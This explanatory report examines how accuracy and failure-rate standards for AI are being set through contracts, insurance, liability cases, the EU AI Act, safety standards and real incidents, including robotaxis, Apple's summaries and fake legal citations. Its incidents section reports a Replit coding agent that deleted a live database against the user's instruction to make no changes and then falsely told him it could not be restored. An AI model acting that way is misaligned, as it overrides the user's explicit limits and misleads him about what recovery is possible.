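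A few insurers do the opposite and insure a model's performance. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for AI that performs worse than expected. To write such a policy, the insurer has to establish a figure for expected performance, which most contracts leave out.

Suppose an insurer tests a chatbot, accepts a 5% error rate as the baseline and agrees to pay for losses from any errors above it. If the rate rises to 9% and the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, the policy covers losses from about 400 of the 900 errors, and the customer bears the losses from the 500 that were expected. An insurer could cover a chatbot with a 20% error rate in the same way, as long as the rate was stable and the premium reflected the risk. Performance insurance therefore encourages suppliers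 to measure their errors and keep them predictable, but it doesn't limit how many are acceptable.

### Lower standards, or the same standard at the buyer's expense

Buyers who accept all these disclaimers may have lowered their standards, or they may want work as accurate as ever but have to pay to ensure it themselves because suppliers won't. It is hard to tell from a contract which is true.

Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for software whose supplier fixes any faults at its own expense. It switches to an AI tool that costs $60,000 and has no accuracy warranty, and it spends $30,000 on checking the output so that the finished work is as accurate as before. It has saved $10,000 without lowering its standard. A competitor makes the same switch but checks nothing, so it saves $40,000 and lets more errors through. Both companies signed the same contract, so you have to look at how they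 check the work to tell which one lowered its standard.

Still, the shift in costs explains these documents better than a general lowering of standards does. Large buyers are asking suppliers to take the same responsibility for AI-written code as for a programmer's. Governments reserve the right to test what they buy, and some insurers won't cover AI errors at all. None of these contracts or rules shows a buyer relaxing an accuracy figure it had previously required. The evidence for lower standards comes mainly from buyers who could bargain but don't, and some of them may be relying on their own checks.

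Moving the cost to buyers may also raise it. A software company pays once to fix a bug for every customer, whereas a thousand customers who each check a chatbot's answers pay for much the same work a thousand times. Each customer also has a reason to check less when money is tight, and a contract without an accuracy clause gives the supplier no reason to make up for the missing checks. The standard could therefore fall without anyone renegotiating the contract. The people who would bear some of the resulting errors, such as patients or loan applicants, aren't parties to the contract and can't bargain over its terms.

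## What the law and safety standards require

Liability law protects some of those people, because a patient or a bystander can often sue a manufacturer without having signed anything. But the law rarely specifies an acceptable failure rate. When a product injures someone, courts commonly ask whether it was as safe as people expect, or as safe as they have a right to expect. If courts go by what people actually expect, a public that gets used to errors could lower the legal standard even if no judge or legislature decides to lower it.

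### When expectations become the legal test

Many American courts apply a consumer-expectations test to at least some product liability claims. In the best-known version, which the American Law Institute published in 1965, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what the community generally knows about it. In one of the institute's examples, good whiskey isn't unreasonably dangerous just because it makes people drunk, since everyone knows it does, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is.

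An AI company could argue that a chatbot's invented facts are like the alcohol in whiskey, a danger consumers expect, and not like fusel oil, a contaminant they don't. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a dangerously wrong drug dose. In December 2022, the injured person could have said that no ordinary consumer expected such a fluent program to make up a number. In 2026, the company can reply that everybody has heard of hallucinations. The chatbot might be wrong just as often in both years, but people have learned to expect its errors. Under the consumer expectations test, that can raise the failure rate the law allows, even if nobody has become more willing to put up with errors.

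People who know that chatbots make mistakes may still not expect one of those mistakes to put them in hospital, and a court could define the expectation that narrowly. Many states also judge a product's design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer design, which the American Law Institute made the main test for design defects in its 1998 revision of the Restatement of Torts. That test becomes stricter as technology improves. If a new checking step costs a company $1 million and would prevent injuries worth $3 million, the company will struggle to justify leaving it out, even if its customers are used to errors.

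American courts haven't settled when a chatbot counts as a product. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a case that could require a court to decide. The pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If the case reaches trial, the court may also have to decide how much accuracy an ordinary user expects from a chatbot's medical advice.

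### What Europeans are entitled to expect

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. People can be entitled to more safety than they actually expect. For example, a tenant who has lived with faulty wiring for years may expect electric shocks but is still entitled to a safe flat.

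Under the directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, courts should assess objectively what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured person could expect. The recitals also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A line under the text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would therefore not be a sufficient defence.

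The corrected text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and the recitals confirm that this includes AI systems. Its test of what a person is entitled to expect is worded almost the same as in the 1985 directive it replaces, so the test hasn't been loosened for AI. An older AI system also comes under the new rules if a company substantially modifies it through an update after the start date.

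The directive also bars companies from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person. The $240 cap on a Gemini subscriber's claim, for instance, would not apply to a claim under the directive. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the injured person need only show that a defect was likely, and the court then presumes there was one unless the company proves otherwise.

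However, the word "entitled" may not fully protect the standard from changing expectations. In *A v National Blood Authority*, an English case from 2001, patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they could not tell which blood was infected. The failure was probabilistic, much like an AI hallucination. The judge decided that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, even if nobody could have supplied it reliably. But he relied partly on the fact that nobody had told the public about the risk, and he accepted that people might be entitled to expect less if they knew of a risk and society accepted it. Later English judges have criticized other parts of his approach. If other courts follow him on public knowledge, widespread familiarity with AI errors could still weaken the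 European test, though more slowly than it would weaken a test based on what people actually expect.

The directive also leaves out most everyday chatbot errors. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. If an agent permanently deletes someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim, but a company has no claim if an agent deletes its customer database.

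Information is also not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same principle to a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to classify, because the advice is information but the AI system that produced it is a product.

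### Warnings that helped OpenAI

Courts have discussed false statements by AI more than injuries caused by it. In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company used the public's experience of AI errors as part of its defence.

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew the story was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

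The court ruled for OpenAI for three independent reasons, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026): a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. For the first reason, the court relied on Riehl's previous experience of ChatGPT's "flat-out fictional responses" and on the repeated warnings he had seen, as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. According to AEI, ChatGPT had also warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it.

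By this reasoning, a chatbot that invented things so often that nobody believed it could never defame anyone, so the least reliable products would have the strongest defence. This makes some sense, because a false statement that nobody believes does little damage to a reputation. But most chatbots are accurate enough that people believe their false statements too.

Walters also argued that it was negligent to release a product known to make things up. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent errors were "industry-leading", and the court gave weight to this testimony, which Walters did not try to rebut. Eric Goldman's blog criticizes this measure because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it.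 Barkett and colleagues were likewise concerned that, in AI safety, companies' ordinary practice becomes the standard by which others judge them.

The case is a poor guide to how other courts will rule, since the only reader didn't believe the accusation and Walters admitted it had not harmed him. Tedone also expects warnings to matter less as people trust AI more. If that happens, the law would become stricter as chatbots improved, because readers with good reason to believe a chatbot are more likely to take a false accusation as fact.

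AEI sees a benefit in the outcome because it gives AI companies an incentive to be open about their products' faults. This is an advantage, since companies would have less reason to issue warnings if courts ignored them. But a warning costs almost nothing, so a company that can protect itself with one has less reason to spend money on reducing errors.

### A chatbot that bound its owner

Air Canada lost *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) at the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after travel.

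Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

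The tribunal held Air Canada to the ordinary duty to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate. Reasonable care doesn't require zero errors, and a company that could show it had tested its chatbot properly might have won, but Air Canada offered no such evidence. It also didn't supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so we can't tell from this case whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

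It is also unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot used modern AI or followed a script. Moffatt used it on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked.

*Walters* and *Moffatt* are compatible, because Riehl knew that the answer was doubtful, while Moffatt had no reason to doubt an airline's account of its own fares. The cases suggest that a warning protects a company best when the user has taken it seriously. Neither settles whether a warning still protects the company when a user has seen it hundreds of times and no longer notices it.

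### Google's AI summaries in Munich

A German court considered a version of that problem in 2026. When people searched for a Munich publishing business, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, then connected the business with subscription traps and dubious practices. It had mixed the publisher up with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

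The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) held that the overview was Google's own statement and barred Google from repeating most of the claims. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Search engines in Germany had previously been liable for other people's content only after someone alerted them to an obvious violation.

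Google argued at the hearing that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but rejected it as a defence, because a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. They also found that the overview read as a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that if everyone treated the overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. That last argument seems right, because a company that promotes a feature as a way to save time can't fairly defend its errors by assuming that users spent that time checking.

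A prominent warning might have changed the second of those findings, so warnings may still matter. The judges did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained. The decision is an interim injunction and awards no damages. Google plans to appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

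Google told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate, but that doesn't address the complaint of a business harmed by an inaccurate one. If Google showed a billion overviews and one in a million contained a false accusation, there would still be a thousand false accusations. Liability for individual statements makes a company pay according to the number of harmful errors, so it can owe more even as its error rate falls, if enough people use the product.

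The court also treated a probabilistic failure differently from an ordinary one. Google said the disputed text no longer appeared, but SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that this wasn't enough for the court, because the AI might generate something similar again at any time. Google could now be fined up to €250,000 for each repetition, so the required failure rate for those claims about that publisher is effectively zero.

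Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about AI summaries that recommended cheap alternatives to branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz notes that each statement in the Berlin summary matched a linked search result, and the court thought users would recognize the text as search information. Both courts asked how a reasonable user would understand the summary, so public expectations matter in German law as well. In Munich, those expectations worked against the company because the judges thought people would believe the overview.

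More rulings should follow. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 complaints against OpenAI from one week in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Many of the states' allegations resemble those they made earlier against Meta, so we may learn little from them about how accurate a chatbot has to be.

### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

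A regulator can set a required failure rate in advance, while courts act after something has gone wrong. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their use, but it doesn't specify a number. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical scanners, and many uses in education, policing and public services. The direct legal duty of accuracy applies only to this category, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that only suggests recipes.

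In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the word "appropriate" leaves developers to choose which measures of performance to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and what score is good enough. Their main example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could get a similar score by telling everyone they don't have it.

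The invented figures below show how much depends on the first two choices. Each app examines 1,000 moles, ten of which are melanomas.

| App | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious app | 9 | 90 | 90.9% |
| Selective app | 5 | 10 | 98.5% |
| App that always answers "healthy" | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |

The useless app ranks first on accuracy, and the one that finds the most cancers ranks last. Suppose the developer instead counts each missed melanoma as equal to a certain number of false alarms. The cautious app then ranks above the selective one if that number is more than 20, and below it if the number is less than 20. Engineering can't determine the right number, because it depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless appointment.

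The choice of test data can hide failures too. If a developer tests an app mostly on pale skin, it could score well on average but do badly on dark skin. The Act requires developers to document the expected accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall, and to justify their choice of measures. In most cases, though, the developer assesses its own compliance.

European standards bodies are writing a technical standard on accuracy and robustness that should help developers comply with Article 15. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe how to choose and document a threshold without setting one, partly because researchers don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The standard for airborne software works similarly, but aviation also has a numerical limit for the aircraft's systems, and Article 15 has no equivalent.

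The Act also ties accuracy to the general state of the art, so the failure rate it allows could fall or rise. If the best hospital AI comes to miss 1% of tumours, a product that misses 5% will look less and less appropriate. But a regulator will find it hard to demand 1% if the whole industry settles for 5%.

It will be some time before enforcement shows which is happening. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission had already proposed delaying the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission said the delay was needed because the supporting standards weren't ready. The proposal would postpone the accuracy duty without weakening its wording.

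### Comparing AI with what it replaces

If nobody can agree on an acceptable failure rate, a regulator can ask whether the AI fails more often than people do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, for example, requires the government to write safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones.

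The comparison is harder when there is no agreed right answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its real-world example is an AI system that helps a government evaluate companies' bids for public contracts. Nobody has a definitive list of the bids that should have won, so a developer may have to argue that the AI is no worse than the existing process. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the existing process was often never certified as safe itself.

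Suppose an agency allows the AI to disagree with its human evaluators on up to 5% of bids, and it disagrees on 3%. If the evaluators are wrong about 10% of bids, the AI's error rate could be anywhere from 7%, if every disagreement corrects a human mistake, to 13%, if every one adds a new mistake. A limit on disagreement restricts how much the AI changes decisions but doesn't show how many of its decisions are right. A small test would also prove little, as with the council's invoices, because three disagreements in 100 bids could well come from a true rate above 5%.

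Repeated comparisons can also let standards slip. If each new version of a system has to be no worse than the last, and the test can't detect a decline of less than one percentage point, five versions could all pass while the error rate rises by almost five points. To prevent this, the agency could keep comparing new versions with the original human baseline. It would also have to know when the system had changed, and Lee and colleagues point out that the agency may not control updates a supplier makes to the underlying AI model.

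### Whether AI faces an impossible standard

In The Jerusalem Post's *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence*, Isaac Ben-Israel argues that people expect a guarantee that AI will never cause harm, which they have not required of any other major technology. Society accepted cars although they kill people, and it relies on human workers who get tired, hide mistakes and sometimes act dishonestly. He thinks demanding proof of absolute safety amounts to demanding that the technology stop advancing. He still wants monitoring, limits on what AI agents can access, and clear responsibility when they cause harm.

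Ben-Israel's description doesn't fit the laws above very well. The AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, the Canadian tribunal required reasonable care, and the Georgia court explicitly refused to make OpenAI liable for every mistake. Some people do demand perfection, though. The Swedish public wanted a medical AI to catch all of 100 emergencies, and under the contract template by Lutz and colleagues, the supplier promises that its system will cause no harm.

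His comparison with cars also supports stricter standards over time. Americans accepted dangerous cars when the technology was new, but later insisted on making them safer. Deaths per mile driven have fallen by about 95% since the 1920s, partly because regulators required seat belts, airbags and better brakes.

Two of the Swedish women interviewed about mammography raised a stronger reason to ask more of AI than of one human worker, which is that an AI model repeats its errors across all its users. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one patient a year with an unusual form of a disease, and each doctor independently has a 5% chance of missing it. The doctors will miss about 50 patients a year, and almost always between 30 and 70. Now suppose all the clinics use the same AI, which has a 5% chance of being unable to recognize this form of the disease at all. The average is still 50, but the AI will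 most likely miss nobody, and there is a 5% chance that it will miss all 1,000.

A second opinion also loses its value if the second clinic uses the same AI, because the patient learns nothing new. Two independent doctors would both miss the disease in only one case in 400.

Shared errors are at least easier to fix. If someone discovers that the AI misses this form of the disease, the developer may be able to correct it everywhere within weeks, whereas retraining 1,000 doctors could take years. So the case for a lower failure rate depends on how soon anyone would notice the error. It is strong for a cancer that stays hidden for years and fairly weak for an error that every user sees the same day.

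### Aviation, medicine, cars and industrial safety

If AI were eroding the older safety limits, the effect should be clearest in industries with numerical limits. The FAA kept its aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours when it issued its current circular, nearly two years after ChatGPT came out. EASA has restricted where AI can be used. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and it warns that EASA's methods might not be adequate yet for software at the two most critical levels. EASA also said that developers shouldn't assign a component a lower level because it uses machine learning.

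Medical devices have never had a single numerical limit that regulators could relax. A company usually gets a new device onto the American market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The FDA has applied this rule since the 1970s and has cleared hundreds of AI devices under it. Because each device can serve as the comparison for the next, standards could slip gradually in the way described above, but this was true long before AI.

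The FDA has relaxed some of its procedures. Manufacturers can agree with it in advance on certain changes to an AI device, then make them without applying again. In January 2026 it also revised its guidance on decision-support software and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation, provided the doctor can review the basis for it. This is the clearest loosening in any of the four industries. It reduces the number of products that have to prove their accuracy to a regulator, though it doesn't raise a permitted error rate. The FDA is relying on doctors to catch the mistakes, and the experiments on overreliance give reason to doubt that they always will.

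The older safety limits for road vehicles still apply, and carmakers now have additional guidance for AI. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for the most critical functions. Like similar standards, it controls software faults through the development process. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements it for AI. A carmaker has to define safety requirements for the AI, including how well it must perform, and gather evidence that it meets them. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general error rate for detecting pedestrians, so each company has to justify its own.

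In industrial safety, the SIL figures in IEC 61508 also remain in force. The 2010 edition already recommended against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 or above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is more permissive but still cautious. It classifies AI by its role, from making decisions within a safety function to having no possible effect on safety. It also classifies the technology by whether engineers can assure it with existing methods, with additional ones, or not at all. ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

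Engineers usually meet an old limit with an unreliable AI by keeping the AI outside the safety function. Suppose an AI controls a robot arm in a factory and picks up the wrong part one time in ten. A conventional light curtain, which has to meet the required safety integrity level (SIL), cuts the power whenever a person reaches in. The AI's errors cost the factory money, but the worker's safety depends on the light curtain. This method requires a simple device that can detect the danger, and no device as simple as a light curtain can detect a wrong diagnosis or a false accusation of fraud.

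## What happened after AI errors caused harm

The older safety limits mostly remain in writing, but they do little unless somebody enforces them after a failure. Five incidents between 2023 and 2026 differ in how often the product failed, who was hurt and whether the company withdrew it. Court filings with invented citations provide a longer record because courts have dealt with this error thousands of times.

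### Two robotaxi companies

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her seriously. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*.

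The DMV considered Cruise's cars unsafe for public use, and its suspension order also accused the company of failing to disclose the pullover at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. We therefore can't tell whether an honest company would have lost its permits over the same injury.

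When Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. But Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a more frequent but less harmful failure and kept operating. In September 2025, new software made some of its cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes this to the software wrongly identifying the car as being in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. In December, its safety board considered how often human drivers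 illegally pass school buses and still decided on a formal recall.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix. Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix was made (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

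One of the later violations had a different cause, an error by a remote worker who was supposed to catch the car's mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that was the first oncoming vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car sent the worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it while it was stopped.

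Nobody has published how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered, so the failure rate behind the 24 violations is unknown. Regulators acted without knowing the rate, and they didn't excuse the cars on the grounds that people do the same thing, but they let Waymo keep operating. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, which would mean five times as many violations if each car committed them at the same rate.

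### A false headline, false references and a deleted database

In December 2024, an iPhone feature that used AI to shorten notifications showed BBC readers a false summary saying that a man accused of murder had shot himself. The BBC complained, more false summaries came to light, and Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. It brought the summaries back later that year as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. Apple didn't publish an error rate before or after, so outsiders can't tell whether it had reduced the errors or only warned people about them.

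Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. A university researcher noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. The refund suggests that the government still expected a consultant's references to be real, but it paid for most of the work. KPMG, another large firm, made the same kind of mistake within a year, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (Hale, 2026).

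In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out and had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate live databases from those used for development. This made the product safer even if the agent made as many mistakes as before, because fewer of them could reach live data.

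| Incident | Known failure rate | Withdrawn? | Standard afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise | Company estimate, made after the crash | Yes, permanently | Existing rules enforced |
| Waymo | None | No, software updated | Existing rules enforced, second investigation open |
| Apple | None | Yes, for some months | Similar feature allowed back with a warning |
| Deloitte | None | Report corrected | Existing duty enforced, partial refund |
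| Replit | None | No | Stricter design, chosen by the company |

Only Apple's case looks much like a lowered standard, and even there the summaries may have improved. No one in any of the five cases compared a measured failure rate with a limit and acted on the result. Severity, publicity and the company's openness about what happened seem to have mattered more. Müller's participants similarly rated a train system more by how dangerous its misses were than by how many there were.

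### Invented citations in court

Five unrelated incidents can't show a trend, but courts' responses to invented citations might, because they go back to 2023. Even before chatbots arrived, lawyers were responsible for making sure the cases they cited existed. If judges were getting used to AI errors, their penalties should be getting lighter.

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers handed over copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

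Since 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin has tracked court cases involving AI-invented material in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which the court only suspected AI use. The list had 149 cases in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

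The growth may have stopped. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline comes from delays in finding cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database contained only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). So Charlotin must have added about 230 older cases later, increasing the pre-2026 total by a third. A similar increase would more than offset the fall between the first and third quarters of 2026, though the earlier quarters will probably gain some cases too. The fourth-quarter drop is larger, but that quarter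 also has the most cases still to find.

Better models may not explain the fall. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations didn't consistently decline, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version from mid-2024. Newer models may have improved. The errors may also be getting harder to notice. A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument is harder to spot than an invented one, and when Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested five models as citation checkers in *Who Checks the Citations?*, all struggled with subtle errors.

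In February 2025, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three UK cases involving AI hallucinations or fake citations, and he expected better technology to solve the problem. His list reached 100 entries in October 2026, including suspected and disputed ones (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). About 64% of the entries involved people representing themselves, and 18% involved lawyers.

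### Whether judges became more lenient

Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, used Charlotin's database to count American cases by year and found 11 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. For 2025 and 2026, she also counted the penalties. The percentages and monthly rates below are calculated from her figures.

| US cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
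| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| Involving lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |
| Cases per month | 44 | 98 |
| Monetary sanctions per month | 8.1 | 8.5 |

The share of cases with a monetary sanction fell by half, and the share with a disciplinary referral fell by almost three quarters, although Langham describes a crackdown by judges who have lost patience. Courts imposed about eight monetary sanctions a month in both years, while the number of cases more than doubled. Both falls are far too large to be chance. A change in the proportion of people representing themselves doesn't explain them, because lawyers' share of the cases hardly changed.

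The typical penalty doesn't seem to have grown much either. In 2025, 38% of monetary sanctions were between $1,000 and $5,000, compared with 45% in 2026. Four exceeded $50,000 in 2025, and two did in the first seven months of 2026. The median amount was $3,000 across all American cases involving lawyers up to October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

News reports give the opposite impression because they focus on the largest penalties, which have risen sharply. ComplexDiscovery counted at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026. One Oregon case probably accounts for most of that, with penalties of $110,204 over two orders, in December and March. According to Bloomberg Government, the largest sums arise because opposing lawyers have learned to ask for the cost of dealing with the fake citations. These awards may reflect how much work the errors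 caused rather than how strongly judges disapproved of them.

The fall in the share of cases penalized is the best evidence so far that an institution has become more tolerant of AI errors, but there are at least three other possible reasons for it. Courts often demand an explanation first and impose a penalty months later, so many 2026 cases may still have been open in July. Judges now alert to the problem may be recording minor errors they would have missed in 2025. They may also be too busy to hold a sanctions hearing for every offender. That would mean courts were enforcing the rule less often, even if no judge had come to think fake citations were acceptable.

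Charlotin's data is free to download, so anyone could test the first explanation by comparing how many lawyers' cases from the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 had led to a penalty within six months. Matching the cases by number of fake citations would help test the second. If the gap remained, it would probably mean that judges had become more lenient, or at least more overworked.

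Judges' written remarks about lawyers who fail to check AI output have become stricter. In 2023 a lawyer could plausibly claim not to know that chatbots invent things, but Bloomberg Government reports that judges accept this less as the problem becomes well known. Familiarity with AI errors therefore makes a lawyer's failure to check harder to excuse, although it might weaken an injured user's claim under a consumer-expectations test.

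Some courts now expect opposing lawyers to look for fake citations too. ABA Journal describes a case in which a court imposed a $10,000 sanction on a lawyer for fabricated citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications. Judges have since criticized lawyers more strongly for missing an opponent's fake citations.

The written rules are also getting stricter. A 2026 court rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. *Commit or Abstain?* reports proposals with a similar aim in California and Texas. These rules mostly spell out a duty lawyers already had. At least one federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it.

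Oregon's Court of Appeals has set fixed penalties of $500 for each fake citation and $1,000 for each fake quotation, according to Shadow AI Watch. Charlotin lists ten fabricated cases and one false quotation in *Mata*, which would cost $6,000 in Oregon, close to the $5,000 the lawyers paid in 2023. Fixed amounts make penalties consistent, but a busy law firm could come to treat them as a cost of doing business.

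Judges care a great deal about how lawyers respond once an error is found. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that concealment, delay and blaming others often made the consequences worse. Cruise had the same experience with the DMV. Punishing this conduct is a sensible way to encourage honesty, but it makes penalties a poor measure of how many errors courts tolerate. If lawyers learn to apologize at once, penalties will fall even if judges disapprove of fake citations as much as before.

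AI errors can still have serious consequences. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

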